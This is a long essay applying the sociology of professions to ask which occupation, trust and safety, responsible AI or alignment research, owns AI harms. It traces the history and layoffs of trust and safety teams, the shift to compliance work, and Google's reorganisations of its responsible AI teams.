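# Who Owns AI Harms? The Contest Among Trust and Safety, Responsible AI and Alignment

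## How occupations come to own a problem

Three occupational groups work to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI): trust and safety staff, who police the misuse of online services; responsible AI staff, who work on fairness and social impact; and alignment researchers, who try to make models behave as intended. Their fields developed separately, and each has its own vocabulary and its own idea of a bad outcome. Now that chatbots are widely used, a single incident can concern all three groups, and companies and governments have to decide whose job it is to handle it. Sociologists use the term *jurisdiction* for an occupation's recognised right to define and handle a kind of problem. Which group has jurisdiction affects which risks get staff and money, and what counts as having fixed them.

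### The three groups

Trust and safety is almost certainly the largest of the three fields. Its professional association estimates that more than 100,000 people work in it, according to Blackwell's *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), which draws on workshops with 33 practitioners. These workers write the rules for what users may post, review reports, remove content, suspend accounts and decide when a case, such as a suicide threat, needs a human responder. Social media companies employ many of them directly and hire others through outsourcing firms such as Accenture and TaskUs. An outsourced moderator typically judges hundreds of items a day, spending a few seconds on each. No single course of training leads into the work, and even founding members of these teams sometimes lack relevant experience. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (Yoo, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) mentions a trained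 social worker who now leads global content policy at Spotify. The harms trust and safety staff name first are mostly ones users do to each other or themselves: harassment, hate speech, fraud, child exploitation and self-harm.

Responsible AI staff work inside companies on the fairness, transparency, accountability and social impact of AI systems. They review products before launch, document what a model can and cannot do, build tools that compare its performance across groups of people, and try to persuade product teams to act on the results. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people who do or recently did this work in the United States, including software engineers, product and project managers, and researchers. Many of their ideas come from AI ethics, a research field centred on present and documented harms, whose main conference began in 2018.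 Their first concern is discrimination, such as a hiring tool that marks women down or a face recogniser that fails on darker skin.

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. They design training methods, build tests for unwanted behaviour, deliberately attack models to find failures (red teaming) and look for ways to supervise systems that may outperform their supervisors. They usually come from machine learning, and many work at AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The harm they name first is a capable system acting on goals that nobody gave it. In the extreme case, humans could lose control of such a system. Alignment is part of AI safety, a wider research field that also covers other catastrophic risks, such as AI-aided weapons. Yoo and colleagues describe AI safety as the newest of the research communities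 around AI and say that much of its work circulates as preprints from company laboratories.

*AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) traces AI safety and fair machine learning (the technical side of AI ethics) to different dangers posed by earlier technical systems. This may be one reason the two fields have quarrelled over priorities. Tasks are a safer guide than labels to who does what, because a company can easily rename a team and the name for the concern has itself changed. Yoo and colleagues observe that it has moved in waves, from algorithmic fairness to responsible AI to AI safety.

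### Competition for work

The standard account of how occupations win and lose work is *The System of Professions* (1988), by the University of Chicago sociologist Andrew Abbott. Earlier sociologists had mostly studied how professions were organised, through associations, ethics codes and licences. Abbott pointed out that beauticians have licences too, and estate agents have ethics codes. He defines professions as exclusive groups applying "somewhat abstract knowledge to particular cases", and jurisdiction as the link between a profession and its work (both quoted in Carrigan, *Generative AI and the threat to the academic profession*). Occupations compete for jurisdiction. When a technology creates or eliminates tasks, neighbouring groups move in, retreat or bargain.

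Professional work, on this account, consists of diagnosis, inference and treatment. Diagnosis sorts an untidy case into the profession's own categories, and treatment is the action the category calls for. Inference is the reasoning between them when the connection is not obvious, and much of a profession's standing depends on it. An employer can hand the work to a clerk or a machine if diagnosis leads straight to treatment, but the work starts to look like guesswork if outsiders see no logic in the inference.

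Abstract knowledge matters because people can apply it to new problems and settings. Medicine took over alcoholism, hyperactivity in children and obesity because doctors could redescribe each of them as a disorder with causes and treatments. Railway dispatchers' central task was close to what operations researchers do today, but they never applied their knowledge beyond the railway, and their occupation declined with the industry. Moderators who know only one social network's rulebook are in a similar position, while those who can explain how abuse works on any service can use that knowledge elsewhere.

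Nnona (2006), in *Situating Multidisciplinary Practice Within Social History*, uses the theory to trace a long fight between American accountants and lawyers over tax work, which shows how one group takes over another's work. Accountants argued that much of the work under the new federal income tax was essentially preparing financial statements, which they already controlled, a move Nnona calls *reduction*. Much later they sought tax litigation, the most demanding part of the field, reasoning that whoever handles the extreme cases can plausibly claim the mild ones too (the *gradient* argument). Lawyers had at least as good a claim to the tax work they lost early on, but they did not much want it because they already had more commercial work than they could handle.

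### One incident, three diagnoses

Suppose a user asks a company's chatbot for a history of a city neighbourhood and gets a paragraph of abuse about the ethnic group that lives there.

A trust and safety specialist sees a policy violation, because the text breaks the company's rule against hate speech. The specialist then works out how severe and widespread the problem is by checking whether the user provoked the reply, whether others have received similar ones, and whether somebody is organising a campaign to produce them. The usual sanctions on social media, removing the content and suspending the account, fit this case badly because they are designed for text written by users, and here the company's own product wrote it. The specialist would more likely add a filter that screens replies before they reach the user, and a button for reporting any it misses. The company would hire policy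 writers, reviewers who know the slurs in the relevant languages, and engineers to build the filter.

For a responsible AI specialist, the same paragraph is a *representational harm*, the term in AI ethics for the damage done by demeaning or erasing a group, whether or not anyone loses a job or a loan. The specialist would care less about the single reply than about the pattern behind it, and would repeat the request with the names of many other groups, compare the answers, and ask what in the training data could explain the differences. Remedies might include better data, a published account of the weakness, consultation with people from the group, or a decision to keep the product out of some uses. *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner* (2022), which draws on job postings and interviews, gives examples of the people hired for this work, including data ethicists, who put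 ethical practice into effect through policy and technical work, and dataset leads, who curate data with bias in mind. It also lists a posting for a "safety specialist" to test language models for failures, a task that an AI safety team could equally claim.

An alignment researcher sees a training failure. The developers meant the model to be harmless, but it learned something slightly different, either because training rewarded the wrong behaviour or because the right behaviour did not carry over to an unusual request. On this view the ethnic content is almost incidental, since the same weakness might let through instructions for a weapon. The researcher would reproduce the failure, find the family of requests that triggers it, train the model further, and add those requests to the tests that every new version has to pass. The company would hire machine learning researchers and red-teamers,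 and would spend heavily on computing time. This is reduction in Nnona's sense, because it turns a social injury into a special case of a technical problem that alignment researchers already own. The researcher could also easily make the gradient argument, that people who can stop a model from helping with a weapon can surely stop it from using slurs. That inference is doubtful, because judging whether a text demeans a group takes knowledge of the group's history, which nobody learns from weapons tests.

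All of these diagnoses can be correct at once, and a careful company might pay for every remedy. The diagnoses still compete because each implies a different measure of success. Trust and safety staff would count the abusive replies that reached users. Responsible AI staff would measure how unequally the model treats different groups, and alignment researchers would measure how often it fails under attack. A filter could block almost all abusive replies while the model still treats groups unequally in milder ways that the filter misses.

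### Arenas and settlements

Occupations press their claims in the workplace, before the public and in law. Nnona describes these arenas as a rough sequence. Psychologists, for example, moved into psychiatry by giving mental tests, then argued for a larger role from their positions in universities, and eventually won payment from insurers and legal recognition as independent providers. The workplace comes first because the boundaries between occupations are loose there. Nurses and paralegals do work there that the law and the public associate with doctors and lawyers.

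Who buys the service also matters. Chief financial officers, often accountants themselves, gave corporate tax work to accounting firms, and by 2000 the five largest firms employed perhaps 5,000 lawyers under the title "consultant". The accountants had won over clients, but that year the American Bar Association's delegates voted against letting lawyers share fees with other professions. In an AI company the buyer is an executive who sets budgets, and none of the three groups has a licence that obliges the executive to use its services. Public opinion and regulation therefore matter mostly by affecting what the executive wants.

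Few contests end with one occupation in full control of a problem. *Future of professional work* (Sako, Qian and Attolini, 2022) lists the types of settlement that Abbott distinguished, and each has a plausible counterpart in the abusive chatbot case.

| Settlement | Terms | With the abusive chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Full jurisdiction | One group takes the whole task | One team writes the rules, tests the model and approves the release |
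| Subordination | A senior group directs a junior one, as doctors direct nurses | Alignment researchers set the training targets; contract reviewers label abusive replies to order |
| Intellectual jurisdiction | One group controls the knowledge, others practise | Responsible AI staff define demeaning text and design the test; engineers run it |
| Division of labour | Groups split the task, as lawyers and accountants split tax | Alignment researchers handle the model before release; trust and safety staff handle incidents afterwards |
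| Advisory role | One group comments on another's work, as clergy do in medicine | Responsible AI staff write an assessment that the product manager may ignore |
| Division by client | Each group serves its own clientele, as physicians once served the rich and apothecaries the poor | One team covers the public app, another the businesses that build on the model |

Sako and colleagues complain that the theory presents settlements as outcomes of turf wars without much regard to what the professions prefer. *The system of professions*, a review written some thirty years after the book, points out that the theory offers no way to weigh its many variables, so an observer can predict where a contest will break out but not who will win it. The theory is also harder to apply here because the classic professions had many clients and some protection from the state. It is unclear whether trust and safety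 counts as a profession, and staff in all three groups are salaried, so one reorganisation can take away their control of a problem, whereas physicians and apothecaries took generations to settle who controlled what.

### Boundary work and blame

Groups also argue for their claims by selectively describing their knowledge to set it apart from a rival's. Gieryn (1983) called this *boundary work* in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, a study of how scientists describe science when they want authority or money. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall, for example, presented science as empirical and useful when his rival was the Church, but as abstract and pure when his rivals were practical engineers, whose steam engines seemed to owe nothing to science. Groups use boundary work to expand into a rival's territory, to keep a monopoly by branding rivals as amateurs or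 frauds, and to protect their autonomy by blaming outsiders for bad consequences.

Gieryn's example of shifting blame dates from 1982, when the Reagan administration wanted to restrict scientific publication because Soviet forces were benefiting from American technology. A National Academy of Sciences panel replied that university research was basic science and contributed little to the leak, which came from equipment sales and espionage. But it also told legislators that basic science was essential to technological progress and needed more money. Gieryn does not accuse the panel of bad faith, since science really is both pure and applied. Likewise, an alignment researcher who calls a filter a patch, or a trust and safety manager who says that retraining does nothing for people being harmed tonight, may be right even though the remark helps their budget.

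In *Jurisdictional Gerrymandering*, Zilberstein (2026) reports that people who develop AI for healthcare describe health equity as a goal of their work but acknowledge that technology cannot achieve it. They claim some parts of the problem, criticise how others handle it and disown the rest, and so they keep a say in how people define health equity without being accountable for achieving it. Zilberstein calls this *jurisdictional gerrymandering*, after the redrawing of electoral districts for advantage. Abbott's scheme would instead lead us to expect them either to claim the problem or to leave it to somebody else.

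*A Healthy Concern for AI*, Harvard Griffin GSAS's profile of Zilberstein, reports that the fieldwork covered three interdisciplinary laboratories, where teams often left ambiguous questions of value to a senior clinician. In one laboratory, a student had built a model that used stool softener prescriptions to predict treatment in intensive care. A doctor in the audience explained that hospitals often order stool softeners routinely, whether or not the patient takes them. The developers therefore depended on clinicians even to understand their data, while their say over equity rested, in Zilberstein's account, on sharing the right values. The study covers only three research laboratories, and a company with products on sale faces more pressure to answer for results. Still, it shows that the people who define a problem are not always those who answer for it, a difference we miss if we look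 only at who talks about a harm.

### Four signs of jurisdiction

In practice, jurisdiction over an AI harm is visible in who can block a release, who has staff and budget, who defines the categories of harm, and who takes the blame for failure.

The power to block is the most telling of these and the easiest to overstate. Yoo and colleagues write that governance roles, including responsible AI and trust and safety, decide what may be released. The people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed described having less power than that. They lacked authority over the product, depended on the support of senior leaders, and got their way mainly when they could present a change as regulatory compliance or quality control. Twenty-six interviews is a small sample, and staff may understate their own influence. But these people held the jobs, whereas Yoo and colleagues are sketching roles they want social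 workers to take up. A review step on an organisation chart is therefore weak evidence of the power to block, much weaker than a launch that a team stopped against the wishes of the product's managers. Some vetoes also go unrecorded, because features that engineers judge costly often drop out of the plan without anyone formally deciding against them.

Staff and budget are easier to count, and for alignment research computing time should be included. Job advertisements help show which occupations are taking on which tasks. Sako and colleagues used postings from 2014 to 2020 to see whether employers wanted digital skills from lawyers, paralegals or people in non-legal jobs. However, a large workforce does not guarantee authority. Trust and safety has many workers, but Blackwell found chronic underinvestment and workers who felt overburdened and cut off from their peers.

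The categories of harm are defined in routine documents and settings: the content policy, the list of topics in a pre-release test, and the score at which a system refuses a request or alerts a person. The people who write them have power that is easy to overlook, because an incident that fits no category tends to go uncounted, and uncounted problems seldom get funding.

Blame is visible in who apologises, who testifies and who loses a job. Sometimes a rule assigns it in advance. NHS England requires both the makers of health software and the organisations that use it to appoint a Clinical Safety Officer, a senior, currently registered clinician who is accountable for the system's safety documentation. Yoo and colleagues call this the most institutionalised clinical version of AI governance work, and note that it lies outside the technology industry. Where no such rule exists, a team can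 be blamed without having any power to block. A team can also define the harms without being blamed for them, as the developers in Zilberstein's study did.

### Rival explanations of a reorganisation

An occupation loses jurisdiction over a problem when another group takes over the problem and redefines it in its own terms. Dissolving or shrinking a safety team is not enough to show that this has happened, because the company may have wanted to save money, ship faster, adjust to a change in the political climate, or move specialists into product and research teams where they could do more good. Jurisdiction has moved if, for example, the responsible AI team is dissolved and the alignment team starts running the tests for demeaning text with its own definitions. If nobody runs the tests, the company has abandoned the problem, which may be worse for the public but does not give jurisdiction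 to another group.

Cost-cutting should reduce responsible AI staff roughly in proportion to the whole workforce. A company that cuts a fifth of each is probably just saving money, but one that cuts half of its responsible AI staff while advertising for alignment researchers has chosen alignment over responsible AI. A company in a hurry will weaken its review procedure before it cuts staff, which would show in how many days a review could take, and whether it could end in a refusal, before and after the change. Political pressure should reduce work on contested subjects, such as hate speech or racial bias, but not on fraud or child protection, and the timing of the cuts should follow elections or public attacks more closely than quarterly results.

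These causes can also combine with a loss of jurisdiction. In Abbott's system, jurisdictions shift after a disturbance, and a round of layoffs is enough of one. Financial pressure explains when managers make cuts, but they will choose the group whose claim to the problem looks weakest to them.

Integration is the hardest explanation to test, because it is also the most flattering one a company can give. If it is real, the same specialists, or others with the same skills, join the product teams with protected time and more say over the product than before. Ahlawat and colleagues found that formal ethics structures and practices often had little effect on what companies built, a gap that organisation theorists call *decoupling*. A central team in that position may lose little by breaking up, and its members might well achieve more next to the engineers. A test would compare the product changes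 that trace back to them before and after the move, but companies seldom publish such records. The public usually gets an official statement and the recollections of people who have just lost their jobs. Both parties have an interest in the story, so dated job listings and launch procedures deserve more weight than either account.

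## Trust and safety: from ad hoc moderation to compliance work

According to the Trust & Safety Professional Association's *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*, almost no technology company had a moderation team before the early 2000s. Website owners deleted comments or blocked trolls as they saw fit, usually without published rules or any means of appeal. The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman recalls in *Governance, not Moderation* (2022) that he left graduate school in 1994 to join Tripod, one of the first companies to host pages made by its users. Staff at such companies responded to new legal questions by improvising tools, and only later turned their decisions into policy.

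The term "trust and safety" came from commerce, and companies have used it since at least 1999. Blackwell mentions eBay as an early adopter. An auction site needed trust because buyers would not bid if they doubted that a stranger would ship the goods. *From the virtual community to "Trust and Safety"* (Guarna, 2026) uses company documents from 1995 to 2007 to show how the term also settled a disagreement inside eBay. eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, wanted users to police one another. Meg Whitman, who ran the company as it went public, wanted a "well-lit marketplace" where the company set the rules. The trust and safety department reconciled the two approaches by presenting the company's control over users as protection for them, and other platforms later copied the model.

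### Why the work was voluntary

American law let companies moderate as much or as little as they liked. In 1995 a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a user's post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. The ruling gave companies a reason not to moderate at all. Congress responded a year later with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields companies from liability for most of what their users post and for removing posts in good faith.

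The shield has exceptions, chiefly for federal crimes and intellectual property, and a 1998 copyright law protects platforms from copyright suits only if they follow a removal procedure. Twitter's early rules covered copyright, spam, impersonation and child sexual abuse material, as the law professor Danielle Citron recalls in Jackson's podcast discussion *Considering Trust and Safety's Past, Present, and Future* (2025). Copyright and child abuse material carried legal risk, and spam drove users away. Executives did not notice harassment doing either, so nobody had to deal with it.

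An American company could therefore abolish most of its trust and safety team without breaking any law, which it could not do with its auditors. Staff had to persuade their employers that the work was worth paying for. Advertising was a partial exception because many countries regulate it. Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, points out in the same discussion that platforms had "ad compliance" teams early on to keep gun advertisements out of Britain and prescription drug advertisements out of the European Union.

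### Growth under pressure

In early 2009 Del Harvey was one of two people at Twitter who dealt with abuse. Harvey had no title for the job, only a list of what it covered: copyright, spam and hate. Harvey asked Citron, who had written about online stalking, for help explaining to the company's leaders what stalking was and how much damage it did. Citron helped without pay, and people at other companies soon asked for her help too.

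These employees needed a diagnosis, in Abbott's sense, that their managers would accept. They worked out with Citron how bullying differs from stalking and what counts as a threat. Facebook kept its definitions of hate speech private until its internal manual leaked in 2011. As the services grew, their rulebooks grew too, and companies hired contract workers to apply them.

Platforms began spending serious money on trust and safety in 2014. That year, harassers in a campaign known as Gamergate sent rape threats to women in the video game industry and published their home addresses, and private nude photographs of celebrities spread across the internet. The press covered both stories heavily, and advertisers objected to seeing their products next to rape threats. Citron had spent years making the moral case to these companies, but she credits the change mostly to advertisers. Allen adds that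 employees had often been raising a problem internally for a year before a scandal gave them the chance to get it addressed. Market pressure also worked better on some companies than others. Citron found Google the hardest to persuade on intimate images posted without consent, although she had committed allies among its staff.

Growth made the teams dependent on engineers. A practitioner quoted in *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* (Shulruff and Menking, 2026) describes the execution videos that the Islamic State group released around 2014. When moderators took one down, someone who had downloaded it would post it again. A thousand reviewers could not have kept up, so the team asked engineers for a tool that would find every copy of a known video and let staff remove them in bulk.

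Facebook went furthest in bringing the work into product design. After the 2016 election, it emerged that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian influence operation, had used Facebook's Pages product to reach more than 100 million Americans. The company told every product team to set up its own integrity team, and Allen joined the one for Pages. *The Evolution of Trust and Safety* (Citron and Waldman, 2026) reports that by then the biggest social media companies had hundreds of employees and thousands of contractors in the field.

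It is debatable how much power the teams gained as they grew. Ari Waldman, a law professor and Citron's co-author, observes that a company can set up a team and then ignore it. Dean Jackson, who investigated the platforms for the congressional committee on the January 6 attack, thinks Facebook's teams won some changes to algorithms and design between 2018 and 2020. But they lost when the remedy was expensive. According to Citron, a sociologist at Facebook found that users who learned which rule they had broken tended to stop breaking it, but management decided against notifying users because of the cost.

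In early 2021 Facebook reorganised its civic integrity team and, by Allen's estimate, told about half of its members that there were no integrity jobs left for them. Some of those staff founded the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit for people in the field, where Allen is now chief research officer. The reorganisation came well over a year before the industry's mass layoffs, so the layoffs cannot fully explain the field's decline.

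### The reversal

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and immediately cut its workforce in half. The cuts eliminated the machine learning ethics team and nearly a third of trust and safety staff. By Blackwell's figures, trust and safety lost a smaller share of its staff than the company as a whole, which looks like ordinary cost-cutting, but it lost much more of its authority. Musk reinstated more than 6,000 banned accounts, and within weeks the average proportion of hate speech on the platform had quadrupled.

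Other companies followed with layoffs, and people in the field disagree about whether trust and safety lost more than its share of staff. One of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees said every department lost people but trust and safety was usually "really gutted". Allen has seen little data to support that, apart from deep cuts to user research and partnership teams at Meta, Facebook's parent company. He finds the loss of the researchers telling because they were the ones who asked users about bad experiences.

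Meta's own headcount is probably too broad to show what happened to any one group within it, because the reported total stayed at about 40,000 through years of layoffs. The company claimed more than 40,000 people in "safety and security" in early 2023, including 15,000 content reviewers, according to Recruiting News Network's *Tech layoffs shrink trust and safety teams*. Blackwell still cited a figure of 40,000 from Meta in 2025.

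In January 2025, shortly before Donald Trump's second inauguration, Meta announced that it would end third-party fact-checking, greatly reduce automated detection, and move trust and safety teams from California to Texas. It also made exceptions to its hate speech rules that allowed more abuse of women, immigrants and transgender people. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025) interprets these exceptions as an attempt to please Trump. The changes affected politically contested subjects and followed an election, which points to political pressure rather than an effort to save money.

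Jackson (2025) notes in *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety* that Meta's share price reached a record after the announcement, and that some advertisers seemed to be returning to Twitter, by then renamed X. The field had won its budgets in 2014 through the threat of losing advertisers, and many practitioners still relied on that threat. One told researchers that Coca-Cola would never advertise beside a white supremacist post.

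### The charge of censorship

To many American conservatives, Meta's retreat corrected a long-standing wrong. They argue that because a few companies host much of the country's public debate, a small number of unelected employees can decide which opinions the public hears. They also say these employees lean left and work out of sight, for example by reducing a post's reach without telling its author ("shadow-banning"). Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said that Big Tech was silencing Americans, as Citron and Penney (2024) report in *Empowering Speech by Moderating It*. Another member of Congress said "How dare you" to Yoel Roth, Twitter's former head of trust and safety, accusing him of shadow-banning her posts. Representative Jim Jordan's hearings raised a constitutional concern. Platforms had discussed removals with the Biden administration, and if officials can get posts taken down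 by pressuring moderators, they can achieve what the First Amendment forbids them to order.

Citron and Penney reply that moderation can also serve free expression, since threats and stalking drive people out of public debate. Practitioners tend to answer by defending their motives. One told Shulruff and Menking that she had never met a colleague "who was there to censor for the wrong motives". This does not fully answer the critics, whose objection is about power as much as motive. Another interviewee said "we're trying to build our own tiny utopia", which is close to what the critics fear.

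The critics' claim of bias is weaker. Jackson finds little evidence that platforms singled out conservatives, and nothing supported the shadow-banning complaint against Roth, whose former colleagues denied it. The worry about government pressure is more serious, but shrinking moderation teams may make platforms more vulnerable to it. When Turkey's president threatened to block platforms that would not remove his political opponents, X complied. Allen remarks that the company had just laid off the people who knew how to resist such demands.

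The charge of censorship has made the job more dangerous. Roth faced severe harassment after leaving Twitter, and one of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees said that most of her team worked under aliases. The US government has also restricted visas for staff it accuses of censorship, which Tech Policy Press' *Moral Injury in the Trust and Safety Profession* lists among the strains on the workforce. When Platformer asked in July 2025 why no leader in the field had publicly protested against the rollbacks, dozens of readers wrote in. Several of the replies in Platformer's *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out* (2025) mention fear of reprisals and of never finding another job in a shrinking industry. Others said that they could win arguments only in private. These pressures make it very hard for the occupation to press its claims in public.

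### Whom the staff protect

For *The End of Trust and Safety?* (2025), Moran and colleagues interviewed 20 professionals from gaming, marketplace and AI companies about the layoffs of 2022 and 2023. They found that extreme content, insecure jobs and public misunderstanding together damaged workers' well-being. Interviewees also described the weight of responsibility and their dependence on other teams. One suspected that companies were testing how little moderation they could get away with around elections.

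Shulruff and Menking draw on 47 interviews from June 2023 to July 2024, mostly with managers and mid-level staff, nearly three quarters of whom had at least ten years' experience. On working conditions, they mainly find that staff carry responsibility with limited autonomy. Staff make decisions that can endanger or protect lives, and they find it hard to stop thinking about work. One recalled realising that leaving up a Saudi woman's post about driving would not change the law there and might get her killed. Yet colleagues often see them as a cost or as the people who block new products, and they can change little without the agreement of engineers and executives. For staff in Asia, the decision-makers are also usually in the United States and asleep during the Asian working day. Another interview study, *Trust and Safety: What's in a name?*, similarly found that staff lack the visibility,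 resources and authority to do their jobs properly.

By far the most common motive among Shulruff and Menking's interviewees was to protect users. By contrast, Denyer Willis (2023) concluded in *'Trust and safety'* that staff focus mainly on protecting their employers, based on 64 interviews and observation of a group that spanned several companies. He argues that the internet has no dominant provider of security, so companies make their own to keep trade and interaction going, and he compares the result to a fortified market town.

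The accounts differ partly because of their methods. Shulruff and Menking asked people about their careers and reported what they said motivated them, while Denyer Willis explains what the work does for the company. Both can be right about the same person, because removing a fraudster protects both the buyer and the marketplace. The accounts conflict only when protecting users costs the company money. In the cases like this described so far, including the rejected scheme for explaining rules to Facebook users, the company put its own interests first. This supports Denyer Willis's account of what the work does, but it does not show that the staff are insincere. Shulruff and Menking's sample also probably includes many people who believe in the work, since they recruited at events and through personal referrals, and a nonprofit ran their study.

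### Compliance or collapse

Citron and Waldman argue that trust and safety is turning into compliance work, with paperwork replacing the earlier collaboration on safer products. They say the field only appears to be collapsing. Their evidence comes from Citron's years of advising companies and Waldman's field research inside them.

The most important law here is the European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022, which replaced voluntary practice with legal duties for platforms with European users. They must give reasons when they remove a post, and they may not use software alone to decide complaints. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks they create, pay for independent audits and keep a compliance department separate from their operations. Fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. Platforms need staff to meet these duties,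 so the Act secures some jobs regardless of the chief executive's view of moderation.

Compliance also affects which work is easiest to defend. An auditor can check whether the company documented a risk or answered a complaint, but will struggle to tell whether users are safer. A specialist who talks a product team out of a harmful feature may leave no record. Waldman explains the shift to compliance using research by the sociologist Lauren Edelman on how employers turned discrimination law into personnel procedures. In a technology company, lawyers convert the statute into memos, product managers convert the memos into plans, and engineers build what they understand the plans to require. The meaning changes at every step, even if nobody is trying to evade the law, and work that had involved many departments tends to move into one.

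Many practitioners recognise this description. Matheus Bevilacqua, who worked on trust and safety at Uber and Zoom, told Platformer that companies now often ask for the minimum needed to avoid a fine. At TrustCon, the field's annual conference, an essay by the Stanford scholar Daphne Keller on the turn to compliance came up so often that Techdirt called it the unofficial article of the event. Workers there also told Platformer that their jobs had changed little, and that new laws had finally made their companies attend to child safety. They were building age checks and systems to detect grooming. Meanwhile, Meta was loosening its rules on hate speech, which American law mostly protects. This pattern roughly fits the compliance thesis, which predicts that companies will put resources into the harms regulators ask about.

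There are good objections to this view. Jackson (2025), in *Is Trust & Safety Dead, or Just Evolving?*, points out that the abuses people blamed on the field's decline that year, such as violent hate speech and nude images made without consent, had little to do with a culture of compliance and came from companies that did not care. He also asks why legal duties should act as a ceiling rather than a floor. A worker at a large platform similarly told Platformer that the Act raises the floor and leaves companies free to do more. In an Integrity Institute survey, 84 per cent of members wanted more regulation of social media. Compliance is also not especially new to the field. The professional association says that many teams began partly as a response to the laws of the 1990s and early 2000s, which is why some still sit close to the legal department.

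Headcounts are the hardest test of the thesis, and the results differ between groups of workers. A UK government report on 26 trust and safety leaders found that 88 per cent expected to invest in new safety technology within a year. This is evidence against a general collapse, though the sample is small and the report was promoting British suppliers of such tools. The investment could also go towards technology that replaces staff.

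TikTok began laying off trust and safety staff in Asia, Europe, the Middle East and Africa in February 2025, after its chief executive had pledged under oath to spend more than $2 billion on trust and safety (Ascott, *TikTok Slashes Trust And Safety Team*, 2025). The company cut the department again in July 2026 (The Straits Times, *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year*, 2026). One employee estimated that about 20 people lost their jobs in Singapore (AsiaOne, *TikTok lays off staff in Singapore amid global restructuring*, 2026). By November TikTok was moving to "AI-first" moderation and dismissed moderators were fighting back (Elton, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, 2026).

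Meta is going the same way. In May 2026 it announced 8,000 job cuts, including integrity staff, according to APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. A month later the company said that AI already did half of its content review. Hutchinson (2026) titled his report on the company's plan *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, while APC describes it as a plan to automate 90 per cent of moderation, which is not necessarily the same thing. In November employees told *The Guardian* about "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two thirds of their people (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*).

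European law has not prevented platforms from cutting moderation staff. Israel (2026), in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, describes layoffs of hundreds of workers in Ireland and Spain as the platforms turned to AI and moved some of the work elsewhere. The Digital Services Act requires companies to have certain procedures, but it has far fewer requirements for how many people carry them out or where they work.

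Citron and Waldman are therefore probably right about the lawyers, policy writers and risk assessors, whose work the law now requires. "Collapse" is more accurate for the reviewers, who make up a large part of the workforce. Abbott's theory predicts this split, since a reviewer who applies a fixed rule goes straight from diagnosis to treatment.

Meta says that in its latest tests, its new automated moderation systems made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 per cent more violations (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Employees complain that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and that users now find it harder to get a mistake corrected. These claims can both be true, because the systems can do better than people on average but worse in difficult cases.

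### What generative AI adds

Generative AI is adding to the field's work while reducing its workforce. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) reports on day-long workshops held between March 2024 and January 2025 with 43 experts on child safety, elections, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism. Participants in every group thought the technology would help both attackers and defenders. Attackers can produce convincing propaganda and fake images faster and with less skill. Defenders hope to use it to detect abuse, run investigations, answer extremist arguments and spare moderators the worst material. Most of the researchers work at Google, which also hosted the workshops, so the participants may have been more inclined than most to see the benefits.

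Generative AI could make child abuse material harder to detect, as well as increasing its volume. Platforms find known images by comparing their digital fingerprints, called hashes, with a shared database. This works because the same images, estimated at several hundred thousand, have circulated repeatedly. A newly generated image has no hash in the database. In 2023 the American clearinghouse for reports of such material received a million in one day, and coped only because a single viral meme had caused them and software could group the copies. That grouping would not work for a million different images.

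The technology also brings trust and safety staff into contact with the other two groups. Kelley and colleagues give responsible AI the work on the model itself, including its resistance to users who try to trick it, and give trust and safety the day-to-day operations. They acknowledge that many of the jobs are similar. If companies adopted this division of labour, trust and safety would handle incidents produced by a system that someone else controlled. Shulruff and Menking's interviewees already complain of a similar problem, having responsibility without autonomy.

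Trust and safety staff have good reason to ask for a say before a model's release, because they know how people abuse a service and their field has been moving from removing posts towards safer design. The law may help them in a way it did not on social media. Section 230 protects a company from liability for what other people post, but it applies much less clearly to what the company's own chatbot writes.

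## Google's responsible AI teams, 2018 to 2026

In January 2024, most of the team that checked Google's AI projects against the company's ethical principles moved to the trust and safety department, giving that department a larger role in reviewing AI products. This was one of five reorganisations of Google's responsible AI staff between 2021 and 2026. Each time, the company said the change would strengthen their work.

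| Date | Staff | New home | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Ethical AI and other fairness teams | One centre under Marian Croak, who reported to Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI | Not published |
| 2022 | Responsible Innovation | Office of Compliance and Integrity, in global affairs | Not published |
| January 2024 | Most of Responsible Innovation | Trust and safety, also in global affairs | About 27 of 30 |
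| April 2024 | Google Research's responsible AI teams | Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory | Not published |
| September 2026 | An AI responsibility team at DeepMind | Global affairs, the division that handles lobbying | About 90 |

### Reviewing projects against the Principles

Google published its AI Principles in 2018, the year its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract. According to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*, such controversies also led the company to set up a Responsible Innovation team, founded by Jen Gennai. The Principles, reprinted in Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023), set seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and being accountable to people. They also ruled out four kinds of application, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms.

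Six months after publishing its AI Principles, Google described how it applied them. The Responsible Innovation team assessed projects first. It included user researchers, social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers, some of them part-time. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, gave technical advice, and a council of senior executives decided the hardest cases. Most of the first 100 or so projects passed. Google modified some, including research on software that reads lips, and held off on offering a general-purpose facial recognition service.

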